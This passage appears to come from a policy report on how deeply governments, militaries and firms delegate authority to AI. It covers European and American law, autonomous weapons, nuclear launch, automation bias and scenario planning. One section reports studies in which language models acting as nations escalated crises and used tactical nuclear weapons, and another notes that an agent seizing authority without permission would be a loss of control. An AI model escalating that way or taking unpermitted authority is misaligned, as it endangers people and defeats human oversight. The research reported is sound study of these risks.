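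The WISeR contractors earn a share of the spending they prevent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this lowers α, which measures how closely the contractor's interests match the government's. A clinician whose employer profits from refusals may be slow to question an AI that recommends refusal. Patients can still appeal, but that only helps those well enough and persistent enough to do it.

### What "solely automated" leaves out

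European law limits how much authority an office can give an agent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Germany, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions where a law permits them and the decision involves no discretion. An agency there may automate a check against a fixed income threshold, but not a judgment about whether someone's hardship is "exceptional".

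The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an officer who signs every ruling an agent drafts has taken part in every decision, however little she has read. Guidance from European data-protection authorities addresses this by requiring more than a token signature: someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome must be meaningfully involved. But a claimant who receives a signed letter can't easily find out how long the officer spent on the file.

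The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided on the loan. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This brings the law closer to real authority, because who effectively settled the matter now counts as well as who signed. The ruling might also cover a ranked list that a grants official nearly always accepts, though an applicant would need evidence of how often the official departs from it.

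Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used to assess eligibility for public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied this requirement from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing benefit eligibility.

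Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so an agent at level 3 could comply if someone monitored it properly. But an override button doesn't give a benefits officer more time to read the files. Oversight depends at least as much on staffing, which her manager controls, as on the system's design.

Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR rule on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many such decisions if people can challenge them and obtain human intervention, with tighter limits for decisions involving sensitive data. British and French offices using the same model may therefore face different legal limits on what they can delegate to it. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its oversight duty does not apply to them.

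### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires both types to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

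The directive doesn't require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases are exempt if operators supervise them. This exemption fits the warship calculation, since it applies where waiting is most dangerous. These defences are at level 2 because they fire unless the operator stops them.

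Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are used semi-autonomously only because of policy. This is unusually direct evidence that delegation is separate from capability. It also means that commanders could deepen delegation very quickly, without any new engineering.

The directive covers only weapons, so a program that searches drone footage, identifies buildings and ranks them as targets could fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly everything it proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, should be treated as a weapon system. At a September 2026 hearing, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026,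 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system at level 2 or 3 could meet that definition. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

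Congress may write some of these rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of how it selected its targets. The records would be especially useful because investigators could check whether an officer had ever rejected a target and how long each approval took. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its drafters evidently consider supervision compatible with wider use.

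The Pentagon is also building a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to supply large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, which need not be autonomous, since a pilot can fly an unmanned aircraft by remote control. But having so many drones may lead to deeper delegation. For example, if an army has 100,000 drones and 5,000 operators, only 5,000 of the drones can have their own pilot at once.

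### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a supplier can limit what a military delegates to its AI models. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

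Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that Anthropic had also questioned the reported use of its Claude model in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and began cancelling its federal contracts, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response. As of June, the case was still in the courts, but the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

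The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or substantially change it without the government's approval.

The dispute was partly about capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A better model might remove that objection, but not the one about surveillance. The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude in future, so it isn't evidence that Claude was ever in charge of a weapon, but it does show that the permitted depth of delegation can depend on a contract. If suppliers can no longer set limits, the limits will depend on commanders, the directive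 and Congress.

### Drones in Ukraine and talks at the UN

An opponent can push an army to delegate, as Russian jamming has done in Ukraine. The jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on a screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

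A human chooses the drone's target, which is level 1. The software handles the final approach at level 3 or deeper, because the pilot may be unable to intervene once the link is lost. Pilots could take back the approach, but they would need many more drones. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, 100 successful strikes need about 133 drones with the software and 667 without it. An army short of drones might not accept that increase, which would bring the delegation of the approach close to level 4. Delegation this deep doesn't require an especially capable AI, because the software only needs to follow an object on a screen.

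Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly in a UN expert group in Geneva that works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement. The group's latest mandate, which ran to 2026, was to draft elements of a possible instrument rather than to negotiate a treaty. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement to the expert group that its draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

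Agreement on wording might not settle how much can be delegated. The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, compares several official standards. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Britain's wider doctrine uses "meaningful human control" and NATO's principles use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A commander could argue that any of these permits level 1, 2 or even 3, depending on the weapon and the circumstances.

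The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes growing international calls to regulate or ban autonomous weapons. It also reports that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to build them if its competitors do. Planners therefore can't predict how much one country's military will delegate to AI without considering what its rivals might do.

### Nuclear launch

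Governments have made their clearest promises about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of these decisions in the United States and China. These are political statements with no means of verification. The draft Senate bill would go further by prohibiting under American law the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

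The draft doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Warning systems raise a similar problem. If an AI system reports that 200 missiles are on their way, the president has full formal authority over the response but only minutes to decide and probably no way to check the report personally.

A human check can still catch an error if the person has grounds for doubt that don't come from the system. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. An officer who learned about the world mainly from the system's summaries would have had less reason to doubt the warning. Nuclear launch is at level 0 if AI only supplies information, but this gives little protection if everyone believes the information without question.

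### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models act when they control countries. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had eight nations, all controlled by the same model. The nations could choose from 27 actions, from opening negotiations to launching a nuclear attack. The simulations began in a neutral setting, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack.

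All five models escalated in some form, often unpredictably, and they tended to build up arms even in the neutral setting. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most severe behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which suggests that one model's results are weak evidence of how another will behave.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

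That percentage isn't an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Payne built the games around nuclear confrontation, and the models may have treated them as games to be won. The effect of the deadline also shows how much the results depend on the setup. Still, they are a good reason not to give such models control of escalation, because a real crisis would probably have deadlines too.

These experiments can't show how much authority governments will give to AI, because the researchers gave the models full authority at the start. To study depth of delegation, researchers would need to put people in charge, give them AI advice of varying quality and count how often they accept advice they should reject.

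*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, measured how much people delegate to AI, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much. Military officers may behave differently when real lives are at stake.

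### One axis or three?

The table places the main cases on the five-step scale. The levels are judgements based on the published arrangements, and the last column gives reasons the real depth of delegation could be greater.

| Function | Level | Why the real depth could be greater |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government services | 0 or 1, as planned | Staff may have too many outputs to check. |
| Albanian public tenders | 0 | Officials may accept AI-scored bids automatically. |
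| British consultation analysis | 0 | Officials may not notice a missing theme. |
| Medicare refusals in WISeR | 1 | Contractors profit from refusals. |
| American target selection | 0 or 1 | Officers may have only seconds for each target. |
| Defence of ships and bases | 2 | The operator may have no time to stop a launch. |
| Final approach of Ukrainian drones | 3 | Flying manually needs about five times as many drones. |
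| Nuclear launch | 0 | Leaders may be unable to check an AI warning. |

In late 2026, delegation within the armed forces ranged from level 0 to level 3, and administration was mostly at level 0 or 1. Delegation in coding was often deeper, as the default settings of Anthropic's coding agent suggest. There is little reason to expect these functions to converge on a single national level by 2030.

Depth of delegation in the three domains could still rise or fall together. Firms, ministries and armies buy models from the same few companies, so a serious fault in one model could make all of them more cautious. People who let an agent manage their own finances may also object less when a tax office uses one. Nobody has measured depth in all three domains across many countries, so the strength of the connection is unknown.

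Other events would affect mainly one domain. A ruling like the one on SCHUFA could force benefits offices to return decisions to humans without affecting military drones. A war could lead an army to remove its checks within weeks while the same country's courts continued to protect claimants. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, AI is central to military operations although adoption has the lowest possible score.

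A planner who averages the domains can't tell which of these events has happened. Suppose that in one country firms are at level 3, administration at level 1 and the armed forces at level 0. In another, the levels for firms and the armed forces are reversed. Both countries average about 1.3. The first country needs rules on who pays when agents make bad trades, and a way to keep deliveries running if a popular agent fails. The second needs a hotline to its neighbours, because its drones could respond to a border incident before any minister hears about it.

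Depth of delegation is therefore better treated as three quantities than one, and even within the armed forces, planners should not assume a single level. If capability and each kind of delegation have two possible outcomes, splitting delegation into three raises the number of scenarios from four to 16. Few planners need all of them. A welfare ministry can vary administrative delegation and hold military delegation fixed. A defence ministry may care most about how much rival armies delegate, and it could learn almost nothing about this from a national average that includes tax offices.

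## Futures where capable AI is given little authority

Firms, ministries and armed forces could all delegate very little to AI even as it becomes highly capable. In such a future, an agent in 2030 can pay a hospital's suppliers with fewer mistakes than the accounts staff, but a clerk still releases every payment. Agents draft disability rulings that are rarely overturned on appeal, but a benefits officer still reads each file before signing. Most functions are at level 0 or 1 on the five-step scale.

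The closest published scenario is the ICO's "Agents in waiting". In it, developers have overcome many of the limitations of current agents and have good tools for controlling them. Organisations run promising pilots but don't extend them, because the legal and reputational risks seem to outweigh the savings.

The ICO's scenario also has few users, but delegation can be shallow even when agents are widely used. Every benefits officer in a country could use an agent all day, and the agents would still have little authority if the officers really made the decisions.

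### Causes and consequences

The ICO lists several possible causes outside the technology, including rising costs, public distrust, missing liability rules, caution about sharing confidential data, and the time firms need to reorganise. Some of these could persist even if agents keep improving. If nobody knows who pays for an agent's mistakes, a hospital's lawyers will probably assume that the hospital does. Distrust can also outlast its original cause. Most people in the scenario know AI from earlier, faulty products, and because failures have become rare, each one that affects the public gets heavy media coverage.

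The harms also change, and come mainly from people misusing agents that work well, for example to intrude on someone's privacy. The ICO expects to investigate fewer cases, but each would be complex because every organisation has built its own system.

Some employees use agents without telling their employers. A caseworker might let an agent answer her correspondence, for example, while her employer's records show that she answers it herself. A survey of managers could therefore underestimate delegation.

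The strongest case for this future is that many people can block a delegation and few of them gain from allowing it. Before a hospital lets an agent make payments alone, it may need agreement from its finance director, auditor, insurer, bank and data-protection officer. Suppose each agrees with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

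Two-thirds of hospitals would keep the clerk, even though most people involved favoured the change. A better agent might make each person more willing to approve it, but an auditor who does so takes some of the blame if it fails and gets little credit for the savings.

However, vetoes like these may only delay delegation. If hospitals asked again every year and each answer were independent of the earlier ones, about 70 per cent would have permission after three years. Delegation stays shallow for longer only if the same people keep refusing, or if a law or an insurance contract forbids deeper delegation.

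### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that AI will change society slowly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the diffusion of those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in how people work.

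Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and wider changes in how people use software come later.

AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. After such a failure, a hospital has good reason to doubt other tools that do well in testing.

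Real-world testing also takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra says the problem is waiting for data and finding people willing to be test subjects. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most rely on decades-old methods, and none uses the kind of model behind today's chatbots. This is good evidence that institutions are slow to adopt complex AI for important decisions, but much weaker evidence that they are slow to delegate, since many of them were evidently willing to rely on a simple formula.

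Electrification is their main historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first just replaced that engine with an electric motor. According to the economic historian Paul David, productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came after owners redesigned their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

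A hospital might have to do something similar. If its payment process relies on a clerk remembering that one supplier often bills twice, someone has to discover this and write it down before an agent can take over. But the delay may be shorter than it was with electricity, because a hospital doesn't need a new building to change its agent's permissions.

### The 2026 restatement

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. In their original essay, they wrote that it would apply even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that readers had warmed to the essay after being disappointed by GPT-5.

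In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than capability does.

An essay by Kapoor and colleagues charts responses to AI by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The authors call this technological determinism, and argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share it. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. The missing quadrant contains people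 who take both seriously.

In drug development, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe, for example by doing some of it in computer simulations.

Whether delegation deserves its own axis depends partly on how much the delay between capability and delegation can vary. If institutions always took 15 years to catch up with capability, a planner could expect the effects of each advance 15 years later. But if reform could cut the delay to three years, or a scandal could extend it to 30, the planner can't predict from capability alone how much people will delegate in 2030.

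### More code than releases

Software development provides some of the best measurements of a human bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied about 100,000 developers who adopted successive generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026. Their coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but they started only 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

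With AI agents that work alongside a developer, the gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software. Lines of code rose by 741 per cent, pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, according to *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), a summary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly code substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as review and integration. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code could not make up for missing human work at all. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, the standard formula for output is

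*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *X* rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, output rises by only 24 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent. But if the work in *H* also rises by half, output rises by 80 per cent. A software firm that already has good coding agents may therefore gain more from hiring reviewers, or from letting agents do some of the reviewing, than from buying a better coding agent.

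Chen and Stratton found a similar bottleneck in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers apparently found more to fix, so some firms may have kept human review because the agents' code needed it.

Developers released more new apps, but Huxiu reports that total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four app stores studied. Deeper delegation might not have produced much of value either, because even full authority to release software wouldn't let an agent create demand for it.

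### Waymo and the California freeways

In 2026, a California regulator reduced an AI system's authority within days. On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless robotaxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

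Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than that of human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own figures, which show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found 68 per cent fewer reported crashes, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

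The regulator could still have been right despite these figures, because an average over all roads is a poor guide to construction zones, where a mistake could kill a worker on foot. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective measures, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so its past record may not describe its current cars. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

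By 12 November, Waymo's cars had lost the authority to drive themselves on California's freeways, though they were no less capable than they had been two days earlier. Waymo could still test there with a specialist behind the wheel, and its driverless cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applied only to California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. The California regulator therefore affected how much authority the cars had in cities outside its jurisdiction, such as Phoenix and Miami.

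### Could the barriers disappear?

Capable agents might remove some of the barriers themselves. An agent could interview the accounts staff, write down what they know and design a new payment process in a week. MIT Sloan reports that the coding study's researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks they found. Cotra has also raised the possibility that AI could apply what it learns in simulations to new tasks, and so need less real-world testing. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

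The objection is strong where the barrier is unfinished work that agents could do, such as documenting procedures or writing tests. It is weaker where the barrier is a lack of permission. An agent can draft a liability law in an afternoon, but a legislature still has to pass it. Agents might help persuade legislators, although people who distrust AI may not welcome its advice on how far to trust it. If an agent took the authority without permission, that would be a loss of control rather than delegation.

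New firms could avoid the slow reorganisation. A company founded in 2027 can design every process around agents, just as the owner of a new factory could design it for electric motors. If such firms had 2 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 32 per cent after four years. Shallow delegation could end quickly in a market like online retail, even if no established firm changed how it worked.

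This is less likely in regulated industries. Waymo had no workforce of taxi drivers to reorganise, but it still needed permission to use the freeway. In many public functions, new competitors can't appear, since nobody can set up a rival benefits office to rule on disability claims. Shallow delegation is therefore more plausible for government as a whole than for the whole economy.

AI companies could also delegate a great deal to agents while almost everyone else delegates little. In its "Agents in waiting" scenario, the ICO expects research labs and technology companies to be among the heaviest users, which it thinks could give technology companies a strong advantage over their competitors. OpenAI's data on its own staff suggest that the gap in use is already large. If agents speed up the development of better agents, the companies that delegate most could extend their lead while a typical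 hospital still has a clerk release each payment.

How much this matters depends partly on what agents can do in research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected papers by leading agents on open-ended AI research questions. But agents can still speed up research by running experiments and writing code for human researchers. A planner should score AI companies separately, because they have the most influence on future capabilities.

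A long gap between capability and delegation might also close suddenly. Once hospitals have installed capable agents that wait for approval, removing the approval step may only require changing a setting. If a large insurer agreed to cover the agents' mistakes, hundreds of hospitals could make that change in the same month, faster than a factory owner in 1900 could have rebuilt a factory.

People can also come to rely on AI quickly. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down by about 20 per cent in early 2025. It began a new experiment that August, but so many developers refused to work without AI that the results became unreliable, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some participants. The refusals show how much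 developers wanted AI but don't measure how much authority they gave it.

This future could end suddenly, which is a reason to include it in a scenario set and to describe how it might end. If a missing law is holding delegation back, planners should watch the legislature and the insurers. If the main obstacle is that hospitals need to reorganise, the change will probably be slower and more visible. Competitive pressure could speed up either process.

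### What a capability-only plan gets wrong

A labour ministry that plans only around AI capability will probably expect job losses too early. Suppose a benefits office has 100 officers who can each read 22 claims a day, or 2,200 in total. AI agents draft every ruling, but the law requires an officer to read every file. If claimants' own agents make it easier to apply and claims rise to 3,000 a day, the backlog grows by 800 a day, or 200,000 in a year of 250 working days. The office would need 137 officers to keep up, whereas a plan based only on capability would have offered the original 100 retraining.

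This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. But those jobs may depend on a rule the government could repeal. If the ministry closes its retraining programme after several years without layoffs, it may have nothing to offer the officers when the rule changes and most of them lose their jobs at once.

Forecasts of the benefits can be wrong in the same way. A finance ministry will overestimate its tax revenue if it assumes that a 180 per cent rise in coding means an equal rise in software sales. Caution also causes harm that is easy to miss, because nobody holds an inquiry into a crash that a robotaxi would have avoided. At the rates in the insurance institute's study, human drivers would have about 2,780 more reported crashes per billion miles than Waymo's cars. The figure would be different on roads where the cars perform less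 well, so a regulator deciding where they may drive would need separate rates for freeways and construction zones.

Low delegation doesn't protect a country from other people's use of capable AI. A fraudster needs no one's approval to have an agent send a hospital 10,000 false invoices overnight, while the hospital's clerk still checks payments one at a time. A security plan for this future should assume that attackers delegate far more than the institutions they attack, and should specify which defences may be used before a person approves them, such as a temporary hold on suspicious payments.

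## Futures where moderately capable AI is given wide authority

An organisation can remove the human check before its agent is ready. In a future where many do so, a hospital's agent pays suppliers without human approval, although it gets one payment in fifty wrong. Agents decide disability claims with error rates that no manager would accept from a new benefits officer, and most experienced officers have left.

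The closest published scenario is the ICO's "Just good enough to be everywhere". In it, agents keep most of the faults of today's language models, but companies and governments still build them into banking portals, schools and public services. The ICO suggests several possible reasons. Suppliers may market agents aggressively to buyers who know little about their flaws. Users may decide that limited ability is good enough, or ignore the limitations because they are under pressure to deploy something.

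Most of the resulting failures are mundane. Agents misread tasks, mishandle unusual cases and send personal information to the wrong people, and "correcting the agent" becomes routine. Some products sold as agents are really ordinary software or low-paid workers. The ICO expects that it would receive a large number of complaints.

Agents this unreliable need close supervision, and the ICO expects many organisations to authorise them task by task, which is level 1 on the five-step scale. But supervision is expensive, and the ICO adds that irresponsible or ill-informed users might skip it. If most organisations skip it, moderately capable agents end up with wide authority.

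### Moderately capable at what?

Agents in 2026 are expert at some tasks and unreliable at others, so their capability has to be judged for each job rather than by a single score. The same model may complete a programming task in METR's tests that would take a person a week, but mishandle a supplier's handwritten invoice. An agent is moderately capable at a job if it handles most cases well but makes enough mistakes, or serious enough ones, that its work is worth checking.

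By this definition, a hospital's agent with a 2 per cent error rate is ready to send $50 refunds on its own but is only moderately capable when it comes to $5,000 payments. The definition also counts losses to other people. The benefits office's agent is therefore only moderately capable too, because if the office dropped its reviews, claimants would lose far more than the office saved.

This future can persist even as AI improves. If the hospital's agent gets better and the hospital then lets it negotiate million-dollar contracts, the agent may again be only moderately capable at its job.

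### How mistakes spread

Organisations can give an agent an unsuitable job without being reckless. Suppose a welfare agency tests an agent on ordinary claims and finds that it gets 1 per cent wrong. The real caseload also includes unusual claims, from people with two part-time jobs or an illness that comes and goes. If these are a tenth of all claims and the agent gets 30 per cent of them wrong, its overall error rate is

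0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

That is almost four times the rate in the test, and about 77 per cent of the mistakes affect people with unusual claims. A manager who looks only at the overall rate may still think the agent is doing quite well.

Copying an agent also copies its mistakes. A benefits officer who misunderstands a rule and decides 22 claims a day will make at most 660 wrong rulings if her supervisor notices after 30 days. An agent with the same misunderstanding that decides 20,000 claims a day could make 600,000 in the same period. Someone would have to notice within about 48 minutes to limit the agent's wrong rulings to 660.

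Agents can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. The ICO's scenario includes chaotic and unpredictable interactions between agents, and much simpler programs have already produced them. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook, for more than $1 million each. One seller's software apparently set its price every day at 0.9983 times the other's. The other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

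0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before someone intervened. At that rate of growth, a $100 book would reach that price in about 52 days. Neither program was faulty by itself, so testing each one alone would have found nothing wrong. The episode was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, but two purchasing agents with authority to spend money could do real damage in the same way.

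### Reviewers who stop checking

Experiments give several reasons to doubt that a human reviewer will catch these mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

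Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they found the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures could easily be different in a larger study.

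Training in how AI fails doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with unaltered advice. After adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. Since the advice on the other three cases had no errors, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

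An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows that suggestions that are accurate at first can mislead experts later. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

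Few organisations would keep a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so these figures don't predict how radiologists perform at work. But the misleading start is realistic. If an agent has a 5 per cent error rate, about 60 per cent of new reviewers would see no errors in their first ten cases.

Oversight can also fail when reviewers know what is wrong with the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and personnel departments in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some received advice from a model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while others received advice from a model that ignored both. The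 researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

The participants followed both models equally often, in 55 per cent of cases. Someone who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time, so the participants weren't obeying blindly. They seem to have given the advice some weight, and no less when they knew it was discriminatory. Oversight didn't prevent the discrimination, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair.

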